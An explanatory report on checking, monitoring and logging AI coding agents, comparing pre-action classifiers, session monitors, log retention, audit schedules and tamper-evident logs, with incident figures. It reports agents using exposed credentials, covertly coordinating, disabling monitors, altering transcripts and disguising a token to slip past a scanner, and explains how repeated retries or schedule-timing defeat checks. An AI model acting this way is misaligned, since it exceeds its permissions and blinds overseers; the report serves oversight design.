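False alarms are a harder concern to dismiss, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with its claim. Its review after the incident covered millions of runs. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false pages. Staff would need 50 hours to spend the full 30 minutes on each. After that many false pages, they could easily treat a real one as routine.

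A fairer test would use the version of the monitor that existed on 7 July, before anyone had studied the attack. OpenAI could run it on the saved records in order and publish the time of its first severe alert, along with the number of false alarms on ordinary runs from the same week. That would show how much wider coverage helps without hindsight. Testing the current version on new incidents staged by people outside the monitoring team would show whether it works on attacks it wasn't tuned to catch.

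Even a correct alert would not have guaranteed a pause. OpenAI received a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, which is much more warning than the new monitor is supposed to provide. The claim about preventing the attack therefore depends at least as much on the new pause rule as on the monitor.

### Earlier probing, and monitors that agents can switch off

Cross (2026) reported on 17 September, in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, that OpenAI's agents began probing Hugging Face accounts and infrastructure on 13 May, 59 days before the July break-in. Cross also reported that the break-in forced Hugging Face to rebuild about a third of its systems.

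OpenAI had already described the May activity in its August report. On 13 May an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face access token that someone had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May other agents used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and then set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI says the events of 26 May took place in unrelated research work and that it has no evidence connecting them to the July attack. Describing the whole period as a single two-month break-in would therefore be misleading.

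On 26 May, a system that OpenAI used to control internet access logged the agents' requests. If someone had searched those logs for agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts, OpenAI could have found them more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's claim of a day's warning covers only the monitoring of the July runs, so earlier monitoring might have given it much more.

The claim is also less certain because OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. On 19 July, agents read the security tool's credentials, which could have helped them do this. OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown is triggered when staff fail to answer a page, but an agent that disables the monitor may prevent the page from being sent. To cover that case, the system would also have to stop an evaluation when its monitor stops reporting.

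## Which actions should be checked before they run?

An operator should check an action before it runs if the action could do serious harm and a later review would come too late to undo it. Few of a coding agent's actions are like that, since it mostly reads files, edits code and runs tests, which its operator can review afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI have built this distinction into their coding agents, and OpenAI has also reviewed its own staff's agents afterwards, so there are published results for both checking actions before they run and reviewing them later.

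### Half an hour after the session ends

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything an agent had seen and done in a session, including its chain of thought, and gave the session a severity level. People reviewed the more serious cases. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest ran on unusual or local set-ups.

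According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor assigned the level within 30 minutes of a session's completion. The clock therefore started when the session ended, however long ago the harm had occurred. For a session of s hours and a harmful action a hours into it,

longest wait = (s − a) + 0.5 hours

If an agent did something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, the review could come 7.5 hours later. At two actions a second, as in the earlier worked example, that is an exposure of 54,000 actions before anyone triages the alert. An agent that did harm on the first day of a week-long session could go unreviewed for six days.

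SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or around seven a day, which is few enough for people to triage. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that staff had reported separately, but staff can report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence about how well it detects harm that nobody noticed.

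OpenAI may have monitored a smaller share of its agents' activity overall. Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined that share as of July 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) puts the estimate at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic. This appears to include more than coding traffic, so the estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the coding figure.

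OpenAI has since rebuilt the monitor in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Probes can read a model's activations while it works, so monitoring doesn't have to wait until a session ends.

### What Claude Code and Codex send for review

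Claude Code's auto mode doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project, because reading changes nothing and version control keeps the earlier text. A classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Users can exempt narrow types of command, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode ignores broad exemptions, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the commands most capable of damage skip the check.

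The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. Only if that decision is to block does it reason through the case and decide again. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to get a harmful action approved, and the tool output because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

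OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox but must ask before it reaches a blocked website, writes to a folder outside the agreed ones or uses certain external tools. In auto-review mode, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees a shortened transcript with the relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up itself, though it rarely does.

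*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked permission for the other 720. The reviewer refused seven of those requests. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

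### How much harm gets through

Both companies have published rates of missed harm, though on different tests.

| System | Test | Harm missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
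| Codex auto-review | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

The 17% is the most informative figure here because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The MonitoringBench figure is based on a more lenient measure than the others, because a whole run counts as caught if the reviewer refuses any action in it.

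False alarms are rarer. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. The quick first answer alone would have blocked 8.5%, but it would have missed only 6.6% of the real overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more missed harm to get far fewer interruptions. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users also approve harmful commands.

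*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of auto mode, found a weakness that stricter judgement would not fix. The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains, so it might delete temporary files or the entire source code. Of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm under auto mode.

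Wu and colleagues then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there without internet access, and shows a reviewer which files changed and what the command tried to send. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the copy. Harm fell to 6.9% with the same agent and reviewing model. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither model was Anthropic's, so the results are better evidence of the value of seeing a command's effects than of how often Anthropic's own classifier fails.

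### Would auto-review have stopped the July agents?

OpenAI did not use auto-review on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It later tested auto-review on records of some of the agents' runs and found, in preliminary results, that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. False alarms matter particularly in ExploitGym, where the agents were assigned to attack software. A reviewer that blocked every attack would have caught the break-in but also made the test impossible, so a usable reviewer would have had to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on Hugging Face.

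The result also depends on which actions reach the reviewer. Auto-review examines only requests to cross a boundary. The agents built their message board with credentials OpenAI had given them for Artifactory, so if the operator had set the boundary to allow ordinary use of Artifactory, the messages might never have reached the reviewer.

Flagging most of the dangerous actions leaves some that get through, and these agents were persistent. Suppose a check misses 17% of harmful attempts, and its verdicts on different attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

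1 − 0.83³ = 43%

If each verdict were independent, an agent that tried a harmful action 20 times would have a 98% chance of getting it approved at least once. Verdicts on similar attempts would resemble one another, which lowers this chance, but a limit on retries is still necessary. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

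### What a check costs

The agent has to wait for each verdict. Caper's median wait was 3.2 seconds, and 95% of its checks took no more than 6.4 seconds. If each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration took 3.2 seconds, the agent would lose about 38 minutes over 10,000 actions. Checking all 10,000 would add almost nine hours to a run that would take 83 minutes without checks, at two actions a second. Choosing which actions to check therefore matters more than making each check slightly faster.

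Model fees in that test were only about two cents a task. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for the classifier's extra computation, which it described as small. Broader monitoring can cost much more. Partnership on AI warns that it may add about as much cost as running the agent.

Automatic checks also interrupt people less than manual approval does. Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contained a refusal. Most refusals led to a retry rather than stopping the work.

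Another problem with manual approval is approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and later reported 97%. A high rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, so the company commissioned an experiment, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

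A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate stayed the same.

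People refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through. Having the same people review those commands would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have passed both checks. Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own company's files, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap between the testers and auto mode is so large that moderately more careful people would not have closed it.

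People do seem to read some requests, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Plans are easier to judge than single commands, and they appear less often. An operator who wants a person's judgement would do better to ask for it a few times a day, on decisions that matter.

Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

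### A rule for sorting actions

Partnership on AI's 2025 framework is a starting point for deciding which actions to check before they run. It considers three factors: the stakes, how reversible the action is, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Under the framework, writing a product description is low-stakes and altering critical code is high-stakes. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

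To sort single actions, an operator also needs to know how soon the harm becomes irreversible. Let U be the loss that would remain after a later review and response, p the probability that the action is harmful, m the share of harmful actions that the check misses, and C the cost of the check, including waiting and false alarms. A check before action is worthwhile if

p × (1 − m) × U > C

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, a check misses 17% of harmful actions, and each check costs five cents. If wrongly deleting a database would cost $100,000, checking a deletion prevents an average loss of $8.30. If wrongly reading a file would cost $1, checking a read prevents an average loss of less than a hundredth of a cent. With these invented figures, a check pays for itself when the harmful action would cost more than about $600.

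The table applies the rule to four common actions.

| Action | When the harm becomes irreversible | Stakes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Usually never, since nothing changes | Low, unless the file holds secrets | Let it run, and check any later step that sends the contents out |
| Delete a database | At once, or when a grace period ends | High if the data are live | Check first, and ask a person about live data |
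| Send money | When the payment can no longer be recalled | Depends on the amount and recipient | Apply limits first, and ask a person about large or unusual payments |
| Change permissions | When someone uses the new access | Often high | Check first |

Reading a file is harmless until the agent does something with the contents. If the file holds a password, the operator's last chance to prevent a leak is just before the agent sends it. One system tested by Wu and colleagues let each command run and then showed the agent what had changed, so that the agent could undo mistakes. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with this system, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval at all. The researchers attribute the difference to credentials that the agent had already sent and couldn't take back.

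For deletions, a grace period like Railway's can reduce U to the harm from a short interruption if someone notices the deletion in time. A check is still useful for live data, because customers lose service as soon as the database is deleted, even if the owner can restore it.

Automatic limits like those that brokers apply to orders are well suited to payments. An operator might let an agent pay known suppliers up to $200 at a time and $1,000 a day. Without the daily limit, an agent could make thousands of small payments, each well below the amount that triggers a review.

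Changes to permissions are the easiest of the four to misjudge because an administrator can reverse one in seconds. If the review comes later, an intruder may use the new access in the meantime, and an agent that can change its own permissions may be able to remove the check itself. The operator should judge the change by what it makes possible. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch before the change took effect.

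Some of Anthropic's customers sort their work in a similar way. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off and approves each step when working on live infrastructure. Messages are easy to send but can't be taken back once read, and a manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that Claude may not send them to other people without approval.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A check on each action can fail if no single action looks harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private answers to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access token. The model then disguised the token, writing in its reasoning that this was to keep the scanner from recognising it. This problem is worse for agents that work for days, because they have more time to find out what a check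 lets through.

A check can meet part of this objection by evaluating the latest action together with the history before it. Auto mode's classifier receives all the agent's earlier tool calls, and Codex's reviewer receives the relevant ones. Many harmful sequences also end in one step that matters far more than the rest. At PocketOS, a check that missed the agent's search for a token could still have prevented the loss by blocking the deletion.

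Other harm has no single decisive step. For example, an agent might reveal a confidential document one sentence at a time, in messages that each look routine. To guard against this, the operator needs limits on running totals, such as the amount of text the agent sends outside the company, and a slower monitor that reads the whole session to identify what the actions are working towards.

OpenAI added such a monitor after pausing internal use of the long-running model. It follows the session while it runs, and can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This avoids the main weakness of the March design, which could leave a harmful action unreviewed until the session ended. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they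 missed to be of low severity.

That test used situations OpenAI already knew about, and the company gives no rate of false alarms. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Pausing a session can't reverse a payment or take back a password that has already been sent, so the monitor doesn't replace the check before those steps. Partnership on AI recommends layers that operate before actions, during them and across several steps, because each catches different failures.

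The layers add less protection when they miss the same actions. If the check misses 17% of harmful actions and the session monitor independently misses 20% of those, 3.4% of harmful actions get past both. If both rely on similar models that make the same mistakes about what a user has agreed to, the figure could be close to 17%. An operator can estimate the overlap by running both on the same recorded incidents and counting the cases that neither flags.

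## How long should logs be kept, and how often should they be read?

An operator can trace harm that its monitors missed only if the log still exists and someone reads the right part of it. Three settings decide whether that happens:

- the retention period R, which is how long the operator keeps logs before deleting them;
- the audit window W, which is the stretch of past activity that one audit covers;
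- the audit interval T, which is the time between one audit and the next.

At least one audit covers every entry if

R ≥ W ≥ T

Suppose an operator audits its logs every 90 days, but each audit covers only the last 30 days. The audits miss two-thirds of the activity, even if the operator keeps its logs for ten years. Extending each audit to cover all 90 days doesn't help if the operator deletes logs after 30.

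### A trail ninety days long

OpenAI's decisive alert about the Hugging Face attack came on 19 July 2026. According to the company's technical report, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory, the service they later used as a message board, on 20 April, 90 days earlier. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 30 days, its investigators would have had none from before 19 June. They would have missed the April file, the first message to other agents on 12 May and the first internet access through Artifactory on 26 May. They might then have concluded that the activity began on 26 June, when agents gained administrator access.

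Some of the evidence could have disappeared much sooner. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory in early July cleared the message board, but responders had preserved the old storage beforehand, on 5 July. A team that repairs a system before copying it can destroy evidence well within the retention period.

Greenblatt reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to a short period, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the May messages, the training in which agents had learned to communicate, and the theft of 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators disclosed these limits. Otherwise, a reader could have concluded that the trouble ended when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

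Suppose OpenAI had audited Artifactory's logs every quarter, on 1 April and 1 July, with a three-month window and nothing deleted. The record of the 26 May internet access would have gone unread for 36 days, until five days after the agents became administrators on 26 June. An audit on the first of every month would have cut the delay to six days and left more than three weeks to close the route before 26 June. The auditor would still have had to reach someone with the authority to act.

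Logs also need to be kept for longer than the interval between audits, because investigators who find a problem have to trace it back to its start. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage intrusions was 122 days. If investigators need another 30 days to work out which logs they want, they need records going back 152 days. Six months of logs would cover that with about a month to spare, but half of such intrusions last longer than the median. Keeping logs for a year would be safer for systems that a patient intruder might want to enter.

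### Six months under European law, from late 2027

The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for certain purposes, such as hiring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, follow it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. Most systems have no list of required entries, but logs for remote biometric identification must at least contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

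Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other law, especially data protection law, can override them. Neither article specifies how often anyone must read the logs. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the frequency may depend on those instructions. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines.

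These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them just before the first were due to start in August 2026. The full text, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), keeps the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 but moves their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

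These rules probably would not have applied anyway to the agents in the incidents described so far, because writing code and taking a hacking test are not in themselves high-risk uses under the Act.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, order an operator to keep any data needed to judge its compliance, but such an order can't recover logs the operator has already deleted. The Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and for the last four and a half of those years the operator may lawfully have no log of what happened. An operator has a reason to keep its logs longer than the minimum if it expects to be cleared, and to delete them as soon as the law allows if it fears being found in breach.

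### Thirty days, or nothing at all

AI companies' own retention periods are often much shorter. Under its standard terms in 2025, OpenAI kept the text that developers sent to its models, and the replies, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Under its terms that year, Anthropic also deleted this text within 30 days by default, but could keep exchanges flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Both companies offered some customers zero data retention, a contract under which the company does not store the text after answering the request, with limited exceptions. These terms vary by product and change often, so an operator needs to check its current contract.

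Under zero retention, a monitor can still read text as it passes through, but nobody at the AI company can go back to it later. After the July attack, OpenAI ran improved monitors over its past records, which it couldn't have done if it had never stored them.

A zero-retention contract may also shift the legal duty to keep logs onto the deployer, because a provider that stores nothing could argue that no logs are under its control. A deployer that signs such a contract should therefore make sure its own software logs every tool call, or there may be no record at all.

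There are also strong reasons to delete logs. An agent's log can contain a copy of whatever the agent reads, including medical records, private messages and passwords, and the people concerned seldom know that the copy exists. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Keeping logs longer also makes a theft worse. If a company's agents complete 1,000 sessions a day, a thief who copies the log store gets 30,000 sessions under a 30-day limit and 365,000 under a one-year limit.

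Old text is especially dangerous when it contains a password that still works. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents found another organisation's credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and 45 minutes later they were using those credentials to store files on that organisation's service.

An operator can address much of the privacy objection by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. The time of each action, the tool, the target and the result take up little space and are usually enough to reconstruct what an agent did. The operator could strip out passwords before writing each entry, keep these details for a year, and delete the contents of files and messages after 30 days unless an alert or an open investigation covers the session. This would also limit storage costs, which have already led the SEC to allow data in the market audit trail to be deleted sooner. However, an investigator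 who arrives after 30 days may learn what an agent did but not why. In the July attack, the agents' written reasoning was some of the clearest evidence.

### Matching the interval to the time harm takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. To decide how often to inspect, it estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, which is how long a country would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's reasoning that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. The table compares the conversion times with the IAEA's traditional timeliness goals, the longest a diversion should go undetected.

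| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the country has already built every facility it needs, tested the process with substitute materials and finished the other parts of the bomb. An operator of AI agents can similarly assume that the agent already has a working credential and knows where to use it.

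The IAEA aims to detect missing metal within a month, which is three or four times the conversion time, so a country could in principle finish the weapon parts before an inspector noticed. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, so a complete weapon would take longer, but it might still be finished before detection. The IAEA also relies on deterrence, since a country that expects early detection may never start. An AI operator that adopted the monthly goal without similar deterrence would get much less protection.

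If P is the shortest time from the first visible step to irreversible harm, A the time an audit takes and S the time needed to stop the agent, then the interval must satisfy

T < P − A − S

In July, 88 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first command on a Hugging Face server. If an audit had taken eight hours and stopping the agents another four, audits less than 76 hours apart would have left enough time to stop them before that command, provided the auditor recognised the problem. Audits every three days would therefore have been frequent enough, but not weekly ones. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, which is less time than it would take to complete an audit and stop the agent, so no audit schedule could have prevented it.

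The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a large amount of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts. Inspectors can catch abrupt diversion by checking the stock between annual inventories. In protracted diversion, each small loss could pass for a measurement error, so inspectors compare everything that entered and left a facility over a whole accounting period. An agent's log needs both kinds of check. Frequent audits of recent logs can catch a sudden theft, but an agent that leaks a few customer records a day may stand out only when someone adds up the leaks over several months.

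Longer detection times may be acceptable in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared materials or activities. Likewise, an operator that has established that an agent has no hidden route to the internet might audit it less often. OpenAI believed its sandboxes had no such route, so the operator would need to keep checking for one. The time needed to convert plutonium stays much the same from year to year, but a new model may take hours to find a route that took the previous model days, so the operator should estimate P again for every new model.

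### Random or scheduled audits

A wrongdoer can work out from a fixed schedule when it is safe to act. Economists and arms-control researchers study this problem with inspection games, in which one player chooses when to inspect and the other chooses whether and when to break the rules.

Suppose an employee wants to use an agent to copy a customer database slowly, over six days. Any audit in those six days exposes the copying. An audit afterwards is too late, because the employee has sold the data and disappeared. Success is worth $40,000 to the employee, and getting caught costs $100,000. If q is the chance of getting caught,

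expected gain = (1 − q) × $40,000 − q × $100,000

The gain is negative when q is above 40/140, or about 29%.

If the operator audits every tenth day, the employee can start the day after an audit and finish before the next one, so q is zero. If the operator instead decides at random each morning, with a one-in-ten chance of an audit, the average number of audits is the same, but q rises to 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The employee then no longer expects to gain from the plan.

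Random audits are worse than scheduled ones at catching accidents. If a faulty agent begins leaking the same database on an arbitrary day, an audit every tenth day has a 60% chance of falling within the next six days, compared with 47% for the random draw. Random draws can also leave long gaps, with a 12% chance that any given 20 days contain no audit. Adding a few random audits to a fixed schedule addresses both problems but requires about 50% more audits.

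| Audit plan | Audits in 100 days | Chance of catching the employee | Employee's expected gain | Chance of catching the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth day | 10 | 0% | $40,000 | 60% |
| 10% chance each day | 10 on average | 47% | −$25,600 | 47% |
| Every tenth day, plus a 6% chance on other days | About 15 on average | 31% | −$3,400 | 72% |

The IAEA's methods include short-notice random inspections, where conditions in a country allow them. An AI operator that audits at random has to make the random selection somewhere the agents can't read it, and has to avoid alerting them by slowing the system down or opening files they are using.

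The expected losses in the table would deter the employee but not an agent that gives no weight to them. The chance of catching the copying in time doesn't depend on whether the agent fears those losses, so an agent that knew the fixed schedule and timed its actions around it would still face the 47% or 31% chance of being caught in time.

### What a four-week window can establish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first assessment of several AI companies at once, covered the 29 days from 16 February to 16 March. The report examined whether the companies' own agents could have started a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, during that period. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the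 companies used and monitored AI.

It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to find and stop. This is a judgement about what agents could have done in those four weeks, given their abilities and the safeguards around them. It doesn't establish that no agent misbehaved, which would have required searching the companies' logs.

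The findings went out of date quickly, as METR had warned. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. By then, agents at OpenAI had been leaving one another messages for a week. The first command on a Hugging Face server came 117 days after the window closed. That attack involved coordination and access that nobody had approved, though it wasn't clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started.

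Repeating the assessment in late 2026 would leave a gap of roughly eight months, but METR expected its conclusion to go out of date within a few months. Each full assessment takes a lot of work, so a smaller update whenever a company starts using a much stronger model internally might be more useful than a full one on a fixed date.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. The July attack supports this, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack, and an assessment tied to a release might never have examined that model.

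The companies also had some control over what the public learned. Any of them could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and all could redact that information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the report. Still, a future round with fewer participants would be hard to interpret, because readers might not learn whether a company had declined to join or had left after seeing the results.

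### Records that nobody can quietly change

Late audits depend on intact records. Greenblatt reports small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood evaluated, but OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use.

One safeguard is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. Software can make tampering visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

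fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry and H is a hash function, a calculation for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all these fingerprints, so an independent party needs to hold a recent one for comparison.

An outside fingerprint shows that someone changed the log, but it can't restore the original entry. To restore it, the operator needs a complete copy in a separate system, under credentials that neither the agents nor the servers they use can reach. Those credentials need real protection, because the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A cloud provider, an auditor or another company could hold the copy. The operator should send entries there within seconds,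 because an agent can still alter any that haven't been sent.

Neither safeguard protects against entries that were false when written. If an agent controls the software that writes the log, the chain will preserve whatever that software recorded. The operator should also record actions at a point outside the agent's control, such as the service that carries out the command, and compare that record with the log. Numbering the entries also helps, because a missing number reveals a gap. Greenblatt notes that the investigators' data lacked a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

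An operator can make personal data in an append-only log unreadable without removing entries, by encrypting the contents of each session with a separate key and destroying the key when the retention period ends. The encrypted text and its fingerprint stay in place, so an auditor can still check the chain. If the organisation holding the copy of the log also holds a copy of each key, the operator can't make an embarrassing session unreadable early. That organisation could then read the sessions too, so the operator may prefer to split each key between two holders and require both parts to open a session.

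## Who gets to see the record, and how soon?

The company that trained an AI agent can usually read what the agent did within seconds. The people the agent harmed see only the traces it left in their own systems. Outside investigators and the public often wait weeks, and then read a version the company has edited.

The table shows the usual position of each reader, though contracts and incidents vary.

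| Reader | What it usually sees | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Actions and raw reasoning, unless a contract forbids storing them | Seconds, if a monitor is running | Every copy of the model |
| Customer running the agent | Actions, results and at most a summary of the reasoning | At once in its own log, minutes or hours later in cloud logs | Its own agents and access tokens |
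| Cloud provider | Requests to its service, without the reasons for them | At once | The account, and sometimes the damage, by restoring data |
| Affected third party | Traces in its own systems | When it detects the intrusion, or when someone tells it | Access to its own systems |
| Outside evaluator | Records the company agrees to share | Weeks or months | Nothing directly, but it can publish findings |
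| Regulator | Incident reports, and whatever it can legally demand | Days after the company becomes aware | Depends on the law, often through a court |
| Public | Edited reports and news | Days to months | Nothing directly |

The affected third party is in the worst position, because it suffers the damage but can't switch off the agent.

The order in which people see the record changes when an outsider runs the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later.

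### The log that cost extra

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to China began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, reconstructed the theft in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

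Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens as genuine, so an ordinary record of logins would have shown little. The State Department caught the group with a different log, MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens a message and which program they use. Its security staff had written their own rule to search that log, and the rule produced alerts on 15 and 16 June. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June.

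Only customers who paid for Microsoft's premium audit service could see the MailItemsAccessed log. The State Department had it through a more expensive licence. In a joint advisory that July, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the theft. Microsoft customers on cheaper licences never got this log, whereas investors who didn't pay for early access to the consumer sentiment index still got the number seconds or minutes later.

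The State Department's access eventually protected the other victims too. Microsoft spent ten days working out that the group was forging tokens, then found the other victims and blocked the stolen key. This worked because the State Department could alert the one company able to stop the theft everywhere. If the department had bought the cheaper licence, the theft could have gone on until another premium customer noticed.

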